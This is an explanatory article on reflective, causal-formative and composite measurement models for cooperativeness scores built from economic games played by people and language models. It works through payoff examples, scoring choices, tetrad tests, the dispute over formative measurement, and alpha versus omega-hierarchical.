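# Reflective and formative measurement models for composite cooperativeness scores

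## Cooperativeness scores built from several games

A composite cooperativeness score is one number that a researcher computes from an agent's behaviour in several economic games. The agent can be a person or software, such as a large language model (an AI system that reads and writes text). In an economic game, two or more players make choices, and fixed rules convert the combination of choices into each player's payoff, in money or points. Psychologists have used such games since the 1950s because, when real money is at stake, a kind choice usually costs the player money, unlike a claim to be generous on a questionnaire.

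Different games bring out different behaviour, so researchers often run several. A fixed set of games given to every agent is called a game battery. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues combined people's choices over many trials of three games and compared the result with everyday behaviour such as donating and commuting (*Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, 2020). Affonso ran 25 language models through 38 games (*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, 2026).

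A cooperativeness score built from several games may estimate a single trait that underlies all the choices (the reflective reading) or summarise separate behaviours that researchers have decided to count together (the formative reading). Dropping a game only makes the score less precise under the reflective reading, but under the formative reading it changes what the score measures.

### The games

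In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which each player earns 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator 1. A player therefore earns more by defecting whether the other cooperates (7 rather than 5) or defects (3 rather than 1), but the pair earns 6 in total if both defect, compared with 10 if both cooperate. Mutual defection is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Affonso had language models play ten rounds of the dilemma, with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector against 0 for the cooperator. For comparison, he cites a meta-analysis in which people cooperated about 37 per cent of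 the time in single-round games.

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each member puts some of their money into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund (the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a version that doubles it) and divides it equally among the members, regardless of what each put in. If four players have 10 points each and the fund is doubled, a player gets back only half a point for each point they contribute, so each does best by keeping everything. But each player ends with 20 points if all four contribute everything, compared with 10 if they all keep everything.

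In a common-pool resource game, players take from a shared pool instead of contributing to one. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) uses a version in which ten language-model players each take between 0 and 10 units from a pool of 100, and whatever remains is tripled and split equally. Each extra unit a player takes gives them 1 unit now but reduces their later share by 0.3 units and the other nine players' shares by 2.7 units in total. Each player ends with 10 units if all take the maximum and 30 if nobody takes anything.

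In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, holds a sum such as 10 points and alone decides how much of it, if any, to give to a recipient. People give away 30 per cent on average according to Thielmann and colleagues, but about a third give nothing, a third give something but less than half, and a third give half or more.

The ultimatum game is a dictator game in which the recipient can veto the split. If the responder accepts an offer of 4 out of 10, the proposer keeps 6 and the responder gets 4. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Offers average about 40 per cent. Responders hardly ever refuse that much, but they almost always refuse offers below 10 per cent. Proposers offer more than dictators give, and some of the difference probably comes from fear of refusal rather than kindness. Consistent with this, personality traits tied to concern for others predict dictators' giving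 better than they predict proposers' offers.

The trust game has two stages. In its simplest form, the trustor first chooses whether to keep 3 or send it to the trustee, in which case the experimenter triples it. The trustee then chooses whether to share, which leaves each player with 6, or keep everything, which leaves the trustee with 12 and the trustor with 0. In versions where players choose the amounts, trustors send about half of what they have and trustees return about 37 per cent of the tripled sum. Trustors therefore make a small gain on average, getting back about 1.11 points for each point they send.

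The money-burning game measures how willing players are to harm each other, whereas the games so far measure how willing they are to help, or at least to refrain from grabbing. In *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025) gave two players 60 Czech crowns each and had them decide simultaneously whether to destroy 30 of the other's. Burning was free. In the original experiment, reported by Zizzo and Oswald (2001) in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, burners had to give up some of their own cash, but most participants still burned. Celse (2021), in *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning*, puts the share at two thirds. From here on, generosity means paying a cost to raise another's payoff, and spite means paying a cost to lower it without provocation or later gain.

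### From raw choices to one number

The first step is to choose which behaviour to measure in each game, since a single game can offer several. From a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Affonso extracts how often a model cooperates, how often both sides cooperate, how often the model cooperates after the opponent has defected, and how often it defects in return. An ultimatum game yields one player's offer and the other's refusal threshold. The chosen behaviour becomes an indicator, a measured quantity that enters the score.

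The next step is orientation, which means deciding which direction counts as more cooperative on each measure. A large gift in the dictator game is cooperative, but a large catch from a common pool is selfish, so researchers have to reverse one of the two scores before combining them. A measure's name can mislead about its direction. Kumar and colleagues' "Pareto proximity" equals 0 when a model plays exactly at the Pareto optimum (an outcome that nobody can improve for one player without hurting another) and 1 when it plays the selfish equilibrium. Adding it to a cooperation score without reversing it would count selfish play as cooperative.

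For some indicators, a higher value does not clearly mean more cooperation. A responder who refuses a low offer in the ultimatum game may be acting out of spite or a sense of fairness, since refusal leaves both players equal at zero. Kumar and colleagues also ran a game in which players risk losing their savings unless their combined contributions reach a threshold. Money beyond the threshold helps nobody, so the most cooperative contribution is a player's fair share of the threshold, which is far below the maximum allowed.

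The results of Staněk and colleagues suggest that money burning is harder to orient than it looks. They asked 300 students whether they would burn a partner's money if the partner had burned theirs, if the partner had not, and if the partner was richer and could do nothing to them. Only 1.7 per cent burned in all three cases, while 45 per cent burned only if their partner had burned. Since burning cost nothing, even mild spite should have led students to burn. A researcher who counts all burning in the ordinary simultaneous game as hostility will therefore mostly mark players down for expecting hostility from others.

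The third step is normalisation, which puts the indicators on a common scale. This is needed because games yield different kinds of results, such as a count of rounds, a sum of money or a share. A simple method divides each value by the largest possible one. Another method uses theory to set the scale, as Kumar and colleagues do with their two reference points. A third method expresses each agent's result as its distance from the average, in units of the typical spread between agents, so the score depends on who else took part.

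Finally the researcher gives each indicator a weight, multiplies, and adds up. Here is an invented agent in three games, with equal weights:

| Game | What the agent did | After orientation | On a 0–1 scale | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | cooperated in 7 of 10 rounds | 7 | 0.70 | 1/3 | 0.23 |
| Dictator game | gave away 3 of 10 points | 3 | 0.30 | 1/3 | 0.10 |
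| Common-pool game | took 2 of a possible 10 units | 8 | 0.80 | 1/3 | 0.27 |
| **Composite score** | | | | | **0.60** |

The same agent's score changes with the scoring rules. Without the flip in the common-pool game, the score falls to 0.40. If an even split earns full marks in the dictator game, a gift of 3 counts as 0.60 and the score rises to 0.70. Doubling the dictator game's weight relative to each of the others gives 0.525. Only the first of these changes is a mistake. When several agents are compared, such choices can also change which one ranks highest.

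A second invented agent cooperates in only 2 of 10 rounds, gives away 8 of its 10 points and takes 2 units from the pool. Its score is also 0.60 because the large gift makes up for the defections. Adding scores always allows this kind of offsetting, which is called compensatory aggregation.

A composite score weights its games even if nobody chose the weights. Affonso's methods section describes a cooperation rate covering ten games, four of them variants of the prisoner's dilemma. If each game counts equally, the prisoner's dilemma makes up 40 per cent of the score.

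### One trait, or a sum of behaviours

Suppose three thermometers in a room show 20.8, 21.0 and 21.2 degrees. Their average, 21.0, estimates the room's temperature, which exists independently of the thermometers. Heating the room raises all three readings, while warming one bulb by hand raises only that reading and leaves the room's temperature unchanged. Removing a thermometer makes the average slightly less reliable, but it still estimates the same temperature.

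Socioeconomic status, by contrast, is formed by its indicators. Stenner, Burdick and Stone (2008), in *Formative and Reflective Models*, use education, income, occupational prestige and neighbourhood as the four indicators. A person who finishes college gains status even if their job, pay and address stay the same. No underlying level of status causes all four indicators to rise together. Without income, the remaining three indicators describe a different thing.

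On the reflective reading, the invented agent's 0.60 is like the 21 degrees. It estimates the agent's cooperativeness, a single trait that makes the agent cooperate in the dilemma, share its points and take little from the pool. This trait is a latent variable, which means that nobody observes it directly and researchers infer it from indicators. The gift of 3 out of 10 is then a somewhat low reading from one instrument. On the formative reading, 0.60 is like the status index. The agent cooperated often, gave modestly and took little, and the score combines these facts under a rule that the researcher chose. The low gift is then a fact about the agent, with no error for the other games to average out.

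Variance and correlation help tell the cases apart. The variance of an indicator measures how much agents differ on it, as the average squared distance from their mean. The correlation between two indicators, a number from −1 to 1, measures whether agents who are above average on one also tend to be above average on the other. Both describe a group of agents, so a correlation across agents cannot be calculated from a single agent, however much data there is on it. A game in which every agent behaves identically has zero variance, so it cannot correlate with anything.

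If one trait drives cooperation in all the games, the indicators must correlate, but a correlation doesn't show that one trait drives them. Income and education also correlate, and that doesn't make status a cause of either. Stenner and colleagues give the example of an older analysis of 490 parole cases. The analysts scored nine facts about each case, such as a high-school diploma, few earlier convictions and a plan to live with family. They fitted a Rasch model, a statistical model that places people and test items on one scale, and treated the nine facts as measures of a latent "ability" to complete parole. The fit was decent overall, with signs of instability in individual items, but a diploma is hardly an effect of parole ability. Stenner and colleagues conclude that correlational analysis alone cannot settle the direction of cause, and that someone has to manipulate one variable and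 observe whether the others change.

For games, that would mean changing something about the agent, perhaps its training, and checking whether its behaviour shifts in all the games at once. Even if it does, broad training in politeness, for example, might have changed its behaviour in each game separately rather than through a shared trait.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the single trait. Thielmann and colleagues argue that different games allow different motives to affect behavior. A player may defect in a prisoner's dilemma out of greed, spite, or a wish to come out ahead, or because they expect the other player to defect. Expectations play no part in the dictator game, because the other player makes no choice. So someone who cares about others but expects them to defect will share in the dictator game and defect in the prisoner's dilemma. A battery with both games will record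 one generous act and one selfish act, even though the player's concern for others was the same in both.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* distinguishes capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities or dispositions, what it tends to do, such as acting out of vengefulness or spite. A cooperativeness score is supposed to measure disposition, but a game result always depends on both. An agent that empties the common pool because it misread the payoff rules will score as low as one that understood the rules and wanted the units.

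Affonso's data show that models with similar coordination rates can differ widely in how often they cooperate. His 25 models all had coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85 in the six games that he groups under coordination, in which a player does best by anticipating the other's choice. Their cooperation rates ran from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In the sample of GPT-5 Nano's reasoning that he prints, the model correctly identifies defection as the dominant strategy and then defects, so at least in that instance it did not defect because it misunderstood the game.

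High scores should be interpreted with the same care. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the tenth and final round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate, whereas people typically do so 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that his design cannot rule out the possibility that it does not apply backward induction (reasoning from the last round to the first) to such choices.

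The highest score is not necessarily the best one, either. An agent that cooperates in every round of every prisoner's dilemma gets a perfect score on that indicator, but any opponent who notices can defect and earn 7 points a round while the agent earns 1. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, and looks for dispositions that lead to mutual benefit even when some other players try to exploit them. A plain cooperation rate separates the two only if the battery includes opponents who defect and the researcher scores the agent's response to them.

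## What the reflective and formative models assume

The three thermometers and the status index differ in the direction of causation. Stating this difference exactly takes three equations, one for the reflective model and one for each of the two formative models. In a causal-formative model, the indicators cause a latent variable that also has other causes. A composite model has no latent variable, and its score is defined as a weighted sum of the indicators.

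### Three equations

Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be an agent's results in the games after orientation and normalisation. Each is the agent's difference from the average of all agents in that game, which keeps constants out of the equations.

The reflective model has one equation for each game i:

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

The latent variable η (eta) is here the agent's cooperativeness. The loading of game i is λᵢ (lambda), the amount by which the expected result in that game rises when η rises by one unit. Everything else that affects the result goes into εᵢ (epsilon), including random slips and whatever is peculiar to that game. The model assumes that each ε averages zero and is unrelated to η and to the ε of any other game.

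These assumptions lead to a prediction about pairs of games. The covariance of two indicators is the average product of their distances from their means, and it becomes the correlation once both indicators have a variance of 1. Substituting the equation for each game gives

cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = cov(λᵢη + εᵢ, λⱼη + εⱼ) = λᵢλⱼVar(η)

because every term with an ε in it is zero. Two games covary only as far as both respond to the trait and the agents differ in it.

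The causal-formative model reverses the arrows and has a single equation for the whole battery:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + ζ

Here γ₁ (gamma) is how much η changes if the first result rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The term ζ (zeta) stands for all causes of η outside the battery. The equation does not restrict how the games relate to one another.

The composite model looks almost the same:

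C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

C has no ζ, so anyone who has the results and the weights can compute it exactly. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, insist on separate letters for causal effects (γ) and weights (w). A researcher can be wrong about a causal effect but chooses the weights, or tunes them to predict some outcome. Principal component analysis, which reduces many variables to a few, also produces weighted sums. Borsboom (2006) points out that indicators "cause" a principal component only in the sense that item scores cause their total. A researcher who applies the technique to game results and finds a "cooperativeness component" has therefore computed a composite but has not yet found a trait.

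Giving away 3 points in a dictator game seems unlikely to cause an agent's disposition to cooperate. The causal-formative model makes more sense for something like reputation. Partners who watch an agent play form an opinion of it based on its gifts, its moves in the dilemma and things outside the battery, such as how politely it writes. A leaderboard average, by contrast, is a composite.

Bollen and Bauldry distinguish causal and composite indicators from covariates, which affect the latent variable or its indicators but are not part of the concept. In their example of perceived health, the covariates are age, sex and race. For an agent playing games, the ability to read a payoff table would be a likely covariate. A covariate can enter the causal-formative equation with its own γ, just as a game result does, so researchers can distinguish the two only by how they define cooperativeness.

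### What follows for a battery of games

If every loading is positive, the reflective model implies that every pair of games correlates positively, but the correlations may be tiny. With all variances set to 1, loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 give a correlation of 0.48, while two loadings of 0.3 give 0.09, which is too small to distinguish from zero with a few dozen agents. The correlations also depend on Var(η). If all the agents are about equally cooperative, the games will hardly covary, even if their loadings are high. Language models with similar training might show this pattern.

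Under either formative model, the games may correlate positively, negatively or not at all. For example, in Bollen and Bauldry's health data, people who reported a hospital stay or disability in the past year were less likely to report one in the four years before (a correlation of −0.23), although a recent or an earlier one could plausibly make someone feel less healthy.

Dropping or swapping a game affects only the precision of a reflective score, as long as all the games respond to the same trait, but it changes what a formative score covers. Bollen and Bauldry add that leaving an indicator out of the causal-formative model can also distort the other coefficients. The omitted indicator's effect moves into ζ, and any remaining indicator that correlates with the omitted one picks up part of that effect. In a composite with fixed weights, leaving out an indicator does not change the other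 weights.

The models also differ in where they include error. In the reflective model, each game has its own ε, and these errors partly cancel when a researcher averages several games. In the causal-formative equation, ζ represents omitted causes rather than measurement error. A large ζ means that the battery leaves out much of what makes an agent cooperative, however accurately the researcher recorded each game. This equation and the composite both treat the recorded results as free of error, so in the composite a single misreading of the rules enters C at full weight.

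Low internal consistency, meaning weak correlations among the indicators, doesn't show that a score is formative. Researchers are often tempted to draw that conclusion after the fact, but Edwards (2011) rejects it in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* because badly designed reflective measures also correlate weakly. High consistency doesn't show which model is right either, as the example of income and education showed. Weak correlations are a problem for the claim that a battery measures one trait, but showing that the score is a good formative one takes other evidence. For causal-formative indicators, *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* lists several kinds, including how fully the indicators cover the concept, how they relate to outside variables and how much the results change when one indicator is missing.

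### An agent trained in one game

Suppose the developer of the first invented agent trains it on dictator games until it gives away 8 of 10 points instead of 3, and the rest of its behaviour stays the same. Its plain average across the three games rises from 0.60 to 0.77.

Under the composite model, the agent has become 0.17 more cooperative, because its dictator game score rose by 0.5 and has a weight of one third. No further evidence is needed, because "cooperative" here means having a high C.

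Under the reflective model, the agent's cooperativeness has not changed. A rise in η large enough to explain the new gift would also have made the agent cooperate more in the dilemma and take less from the pool, so the extra 5 points belong in ε, like the extra degrees on the thermometer with the warmed bulb. The score of 0.77 is misleading, and the dictator game no longer works as a measure for this agent. A researcher who knew nothing of the training would probably miss this, because the larger gift would raise the estimate of η under the usual formulas.

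Under the causal-formative model, raising the dictator-game score by 0.5 raises cooperativeness, η, by 0.5γ if the disturbance ζ stays the same. If γ is 0.2, η rises by 0.10. This is an empirical claim, because anything that cooperativeness affects should change too. If η is the agent's reputation, partners who see the larger gifts should rate the agent more highly. If they don't, either γ is zero or the model is wrong.

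The developer therefore has to measure something outside the battery to tell the readings apart. The reflective model predicts no change there, except in behaviour, such as donating, that is close enough to the dictator game for the training to affect it directly. The causal-formative model predicts a change in whatever η influences, and the composite model makes no prediction.

Bollen and Bauldry recommend imagining a change in the construct and asking whether the indicator would change, then doing the reverse. Someone who starts to feel healthier will probably rate their health higher, but feeling healthier does not change whether they were in hospital last year. A hospital stay may well change how healthy a person feels. They therefore treat the rating as an effect of perceived health and the stay as a cause. For a battery of games, the test is to imagine an agent becoming more cooperative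 in general and ask what it would do differently in each game. It would presumably contribute more to a common fund. Whether it would accept lower offers in the ultimatum game is much less clear, which is a reason to keep that indicator out of a reflective score.

### The tetrad test

Researchers can test the reflective model's prediction with four or more games. With three games, the three covariances are just enough to work out the three loadings, so nothing is left to test.

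Take four games with invented loadings of 0.8 for the prisoner's dilemma (game 1), 0.6 for the dictator game (2), 0.7 for the public goods game (3) and 0.5 for the trustee's return in the trust game (4). All variances are 1, so each covariance is the product of two loadings:

| | Dictator game | Public goods game | Trustee's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Dictator game | | 0.42 | 0.30 |
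| Public goods game | | | 0.35 |

With σ₁₂ as the covariance of games 1 and 2, σ₁₂σ₃₄ is 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168. The other two ways of pairing the games give the same result: σ₁₃σ₂₄ is 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168, and σ₁₄σ₂₃ is 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168. The three are equal because each is the product of the same four loadings. The difference between two such products is called a tetrad. If a single trait underlies the games and their errors are unrelated, every tetrad vanishes, meaning it equals zero, whatever the loadings are. A model with four causal-formative indicators doesn't require any tetrad to vanish, because the indicators' covariances can take any values.

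Now suppose that expectations also matter, and agents who expect others to defect cooperate less in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game but not in the other two games. This raises the covariance of games 1 and 3 by 0.20, to 0.76. The product σ₁₃σ₂₄ rises to 0.228 while the other two products remain at 0.168, so one trait no longer explains the data.

In real data no tetrad is exactly zero. Bollen and Ting's test allows for sampling error and combines the tetrads into a chi-square statistic, which is large when they are further from zero than chance would explain.

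A failed test doesn't make the score formative. In the example, two latent variables (cooperativeness and expectations) produced the failure, and both are reflective. A pass can also be uninformative. Four uncorrelated games pass because the products of covariances being compared are all zero, so a researcher has to check the covariances first. The chi-square approximation also relies on a large sample. With only 25 agents, for example, a battery could pass because the test had too little data to detect a violation.

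### Why a causal-formative variable needs outcomes

Suppose a researcher has three games and wants to estimate the γs. The data consist of the variances and covariances of x₁, x₂ and x₃. None of these involves η, so every set of γs fits the data equally well. Statisticians call such a model unidentified. Adding more games would not help, and the researcher has to add something that η affects.

Let y₁ be the rating that partners give the agent, with y₁ = η + ε₁, so that η is on the same scale as the rating. Putting the causal-formative equation in place of η gives

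y₁ = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + (ζ + ε₁)

An ordinary regression of the ratings on the game results now estimates the γs, but ζ and ε₁ appear only as a sum. If the games explain little of the variation in the ratings, the researcher can't tell whether the games miss most of cooperativeness or the partners rated carelessly.

A second effect solves this. Let y₂ be how often partners choose to play with the agent again, and suppose y₂ = λη + ε₂. Assume also that ε₂ is unrelated to ε₁ and that neither outcome influences the other. Regressing y₂ on the games gives λγ₁, λγ₂ and λγ₃, and dividing any of these by the matching γ gives λ. Since cov(y₁, y₂) = λVar(η), we can then find the variance of η, and from it the variances of ζ and of the errors. The model requires λ to be the same for every game, so checking whether it is also tests the score against outside behaviour.

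Bollen and Bauldry applied both tools to 483 respondents from the 1991 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. Three questions concerned events: an illness that led to a doctor's visit in the past year, a hospital stay or disability in the past year, and a hospital stay or disability in the four years before that. In the other two, respondents rated their health and their satisfaction with it. A model in which perceived health causes all five answers clearly failed the tetrad test (chi-square 38.76 with 5 degrees of freedom). A model in which the three events cause perceived health, which in turn causes the two ratings, passed (1.66 with 2 degrees of freedom, p = 0.44). The events explained only 19 per cent of the variance in perceived health, and ζ accounted for the other 81 per cent, so a composite of the events would have been a poor substitute for perceived health. When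 Bollen and Bauldry used the sum of the events instead, the estimated effect on satisfaction fell from 1.82 to 0.86. They caution that other models might fit just as well.

Few game batteries include two such outcomes. A researcher who has only the games cannot use the causal-formative model, so the score is either an estimate of one trait or a composite.

### The dispute over formative measurement

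In 1964, the sociologist Hubert Blalock seems to have been the first to distinguish indicators that cause a latent variable from indicators that it causes. According to Bollen and Bauldry, interest in the distinction grew rapidly after a 1991 article by Bollen and Lennox challenged the conventional rule that good indicators must correlate with each other. The rule makes sense for indicators that a latent variable causes, but indicators that cause the variable need not correlate.

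The first major backlash against formative measurement came when Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007), in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, advised researchers to choose reflective measures whenever possible. They did so largely because of interpretational confounding, in which the data give a latent variable a different meaning from the one the researcher intended. A causal-formative variable needs outcomes, so its coefficients may depend on which outcomes the researcher chooses. Suppose one team uses donations as the outcome and finds a γ of 0.6 for the dictator game and 0.2 for the public goods game, while another uses output in group projects and finds the reverse. Both teams call the result cooperativeness, but they would rank agents differently. The sociologist David Heise had warned in 1972 that a variable built this way is "the composite that best predicts the dependent variable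 in the analysis".

Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, replied that wrong models cause the problem. If the games cause one variable η, and η causes both donations and project output, the γs will agree whichever outcome the researcher uses, apart from sampling error and a change of scale. When they disagree, as they do for the two teams, no single η lies between the games and the outcomes. The change in the coefficients is then a useful sign that the model is wrong, provided that the model includes enough outcomes to reveal it.

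Bollen and Bauldry later argued that the dispute came from confusing two models. In their account, causal-formative coefficients should be stable across outcomes, while composite weights tuned to an outcome will change with it. This is a good defence of the causal-formative model, but Howell and colleagues' criticism still applies to tuned composites. Fixing a composite's weights in advance avoids the problem because no outcome affects them, but the composite's meaning then depends entirely on the researcher's choice.

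Edwards had earlier treated formative models as potentially viable, but he later went further than Howell and colleagues and called for researchers to abandon them altogether. One of his objections is that combining separate measures makes the result ambiguous. Survey designers avoid asking for a single rating of several things, such as an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness, because nobody can tell what the answer refers to. Asking three separate questions and then merging the answers brings the ambiguity back. The two invented agents that behaved very differently but both scored 0.60 show that this is a real problem for a cooperativeness score.

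He also objects to the causal language. If a score consists of its indicators, a larger gift is part of the higher score and cannot be its cause, since a cause and its effect have to be distinct. This objection applies to anyone who computes a composite and then describes the games as causing it. It is weaker for the reputation example, where the partners' opinion exists separately from the agent's moves.

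Critics and defenders of formative models disagree less about measurement error than their rhetoric suggests. Edwards objects that formative models treat recorded data as free of error, although a person's reported income, for example, may differ from what they earned. He proposes making each facet a latent variable with several reflective measures of its own, and letting the facets cause the general construct. Bollen and Bauldry propose essentially the same equations for indicators that contain error. In a game battery, several dictator games with different stakes would measure giving, several dilemmas would measure cooperation under temptation, and these two facets would cause cooperativeness. The researcher would still need outcomes of cooperativeness to estimate the facets' effects on it. When a construct is only a combination of its parts, Edwards recommends dropping the combination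 and analysing the parts jointly, which here would mean reporting the games separately.

*In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) answers seven common criticisms of these indicators, including those about multiple dimensions, error and shifting meaning. Bollen and Diamantopoulos argue that critics mostly fail to distinguish causal-formative from composite indicators, use circular reasoning, or treat problems shared by all indicators as unique to causal-formative ones. They subtitled the article "A Minority Report", and *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* likewise lists them among the few exceptions to a general rejection of formative measurement.

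Much of the dispute does not apply to the typical cooperativeness score. Both sides are arguing about how to measure a latent variable, and a fixed-weight average of games does not have to measure one. Bollen and Bauldry consider that the question of validity (whether an indicator measures what it should) does not apply to composites. A researcher who publishes a composite must instead explain why these behaviours are worth adding up in these proportions.

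More recently, *Constructed Measures and Causal Inference* argued that data will often violate both the reflective and the formative model, because the real causes usually have several dimensions, while both models have them act through a single η. This seems true of cooperation in games if concern for others, expectations and fear of exploitation all affect it. Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) mention other possibilities, including that indicators draw on partly overlapping mental processes or influence one another directly. Scores in different games might correlate because every game requires an agent to work out payoffs, or because an agent that has just been exploited by a partner in one game gives less in the next.

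### Whether the trait exists inside an agent

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that the reflective model makes sense only if the latent variable is real, but that data on differences between individuals provide almost no evidence about what goes on within any one of them. By this argument, even if a battery passes every test and one latent variable accounts for the differences between agents, it does not follow that each agent has an amount of cooperativeness inside it that produces its choices.

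A probability in a measurement model can be read in two ways. Suppose that agents at a given level of the latent variable η have a 70 per cent chance of cooperating in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. This could mean that each agent cooperates in 70 per cent of its attempts, or that 70 per cent of the agents always cooperate and the rest never do. If each agent plays only once, the data look the same in both cases. The assumption that the model has the same form within individuals as between them is called local homogeneity, and it does not follow from the rest of the model. It cannot be tested in people, because the experimenter would have to erase their memory between attempts.

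Software may be an exception, because a language model can play the same game hundreds of times with no record of earlier attempts. A researcher can then see whether its choices vary from run to run, which would distinguish between the two readings of the 70 per cent. This would not show that one internal trait produces the model's choices in all the games.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger later objected that a cause in a population must be a cause for at least one member of it. If differences in intelligence cause differences in test scores, then changing one person's intelligence should change that person's score. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that a person's position on a latent variable is relative to other people. If John is one standard deviation above the average, he can drop to the average either because he changes or because everyone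 else improves by one standard deviation while he stays the same. Whether John smokes, by contrast, has nothing to do with anyone else.

In a game battery, "gave away 3 of 10 points" describes an agent's behaviour without reference to other agents. A cooperativeness value (η) of 1 means only that the agent is one standard deviation more cooperative than the average agent in the study. If developers replace the other agents with more generous models, its η falls even though its behaviour has not changed.

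Borsboom writes that this purely comparative reading is logically possible, but he finds it unsatisfying because it makes little sense of research that looks for the genes or brain structures behind a trait. It makes equally little sense of a developer's hope of making an agent more cooperative in general by changing some inner disposition. Correlations between agents do not establish that such a disposition exists.

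## When an average across games measures one trait

Any set of game results can be averaged, even if the games have nothing in common, but the average estimates a single trait only under five conditions. One general factor must account for the correlations among all the games. More of the trait must raise the score in every game. The loadings must be similar, the errors must be unrelated across games, and the relation between trait and choice must be the same for every agent.

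### What breaks when a condition fails

Averaging the reflective equation over k games gives

x̄ = λ̄η + ε̄

where the bars mark averages. If the errors are unrelated, the variance of ε̄ is the average error variance divided by k, so error shrinks as the battery grows while the trait's contribution stays the same. Take ten games with loadings of 0.6 and variances of 1. In any single game, the trait accounts for 36 per cent of the variance between agents. In the average it accounts for 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.064), or 85 per cent.

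Without a general factor, this gain in precision is misleading. If scores in five games depend only on generosity and scores in five others depend only on an agent's restraint from spite, the average rises with either trait. Adding more games of both kinds would make the average more repeatable, but the average would still mix two traits.

In a small battery, scoring one game in the wrong direction makes the average a much worse measure of the trait. If three games each load at 0.6 on the trait, it accounts for 63 per cent of the variance in their average. If the researcher forgets to reverse one of them, its loading becomes −0.6, the average loading falls to 0.2, and the trait's share drops to 16 per cent.

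Unequal loadings are less serious, because the average still measures only one trait, but averaging then wastes information. The trait accounts for 81 per cent of the variance in a game with a loading of 0.9. Averaging that game with four others that load at 0.3 lowers the share to 54 per cent, so the first game alone would be a better measure.

Errors that are correlated across games don't average out. Suppose that cooperativeness and understanding of the rules are unrelated, and that each has a loading of 0.4 in every game. In an average of ten games, each trait accounts for 41 per cent of the variance. With a hundred games, each accounts for 49 per cent, and no number of games raises cooperativeness's share above half. Researchers can't detect this problem from the correlations between games, because a single factor that blends cooperativeness and understanding fits them perfectly.

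The last condition is that the reflective model describes every agent. The model has one loading per game and applies it to all of them. But one agent's offers in the ultimatum game may rise with its concern for the responder, while another's rise with its fear of refusal. The same offer then indicates different things about the two agents, so ranking them by it makes little sense. Correlations are calculated across all the agents, so a few agents that the model does not describe can easily go undetected.

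### Alpha and omega-hierarchical

Researchers most often check a score of this kind with Cronbach's alpha, which compares the variance of the total with the variances of its parts:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − ΣVar(xᵢ)/Var(Σxᵢ))

If the games are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances and alpha is zero. The more the games covary, the larger the variance of the total and the closer alpha comes to 1. When every game has a variance of 1, the formula reduces to

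α = kr̄ / (1 + (k − 1)r̄)

where r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of games. Alpha therefore depends only on how many games there are and how strongly they correlate on average. Forty games that correlate at a mere 0.1 reach 0.82, well above 0.7, a common rule of thumb for an acceptable score.

Ten games whose scores all correlate with each other at 0.2 have an alpha of 2/2.8, or 0.71. Here a single factor with loadings of about 0.45 explains every correlation, and alpha equals the share of the total score's variance that comes from this factor.

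A second battery might have five generosity games and five games that measure restraint from spite, with correlations of 0.5 within each set and 0 between the sets. Of the 45 pairs of games, 20 correlate at 0.5 and 25 don't correlate at all, so the average correlation is 0.22 and alpha is 0.74. That alpha is slightly higher than the one-trait battery's, even though this battery has no general factor. The two batteries differ in how their correlations are arranged, but alpha doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the average correlation.

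The same thing happens with real questionnaires. In *Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators*, Beauducel, Leue and Hilger (2016) gave 191 students a 20-item anxiety scale. Alpha was 0.92, but a one-factor model had a comparative fit index of only 0.831. This index measures how much better a model fits than one in which the items are unrelated, and researchers usually look for 0.95 or more.

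Omega-hierarchical asks the right question more directly. It starts from a bifactor model, in which each game responds to a general factor, to a group factor that it shares only with similar games, and to its own error. All the factors are unrelated to one another. Omega-hierarchical is the share of the total's variance that comes from the general factor:

ωₕ = (sum of the general loadings)² / Var(Σxᵢ)

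The table adds a third battery, in which the generosity games and the restraint games correlate at 0.2 with each other.

| Ten games | Average correlation | Alpha | Omega-hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs correlate at 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Two sets of five: 0.5 within, 0 between | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Two sets of five: 0.5 within, 0.2 between | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

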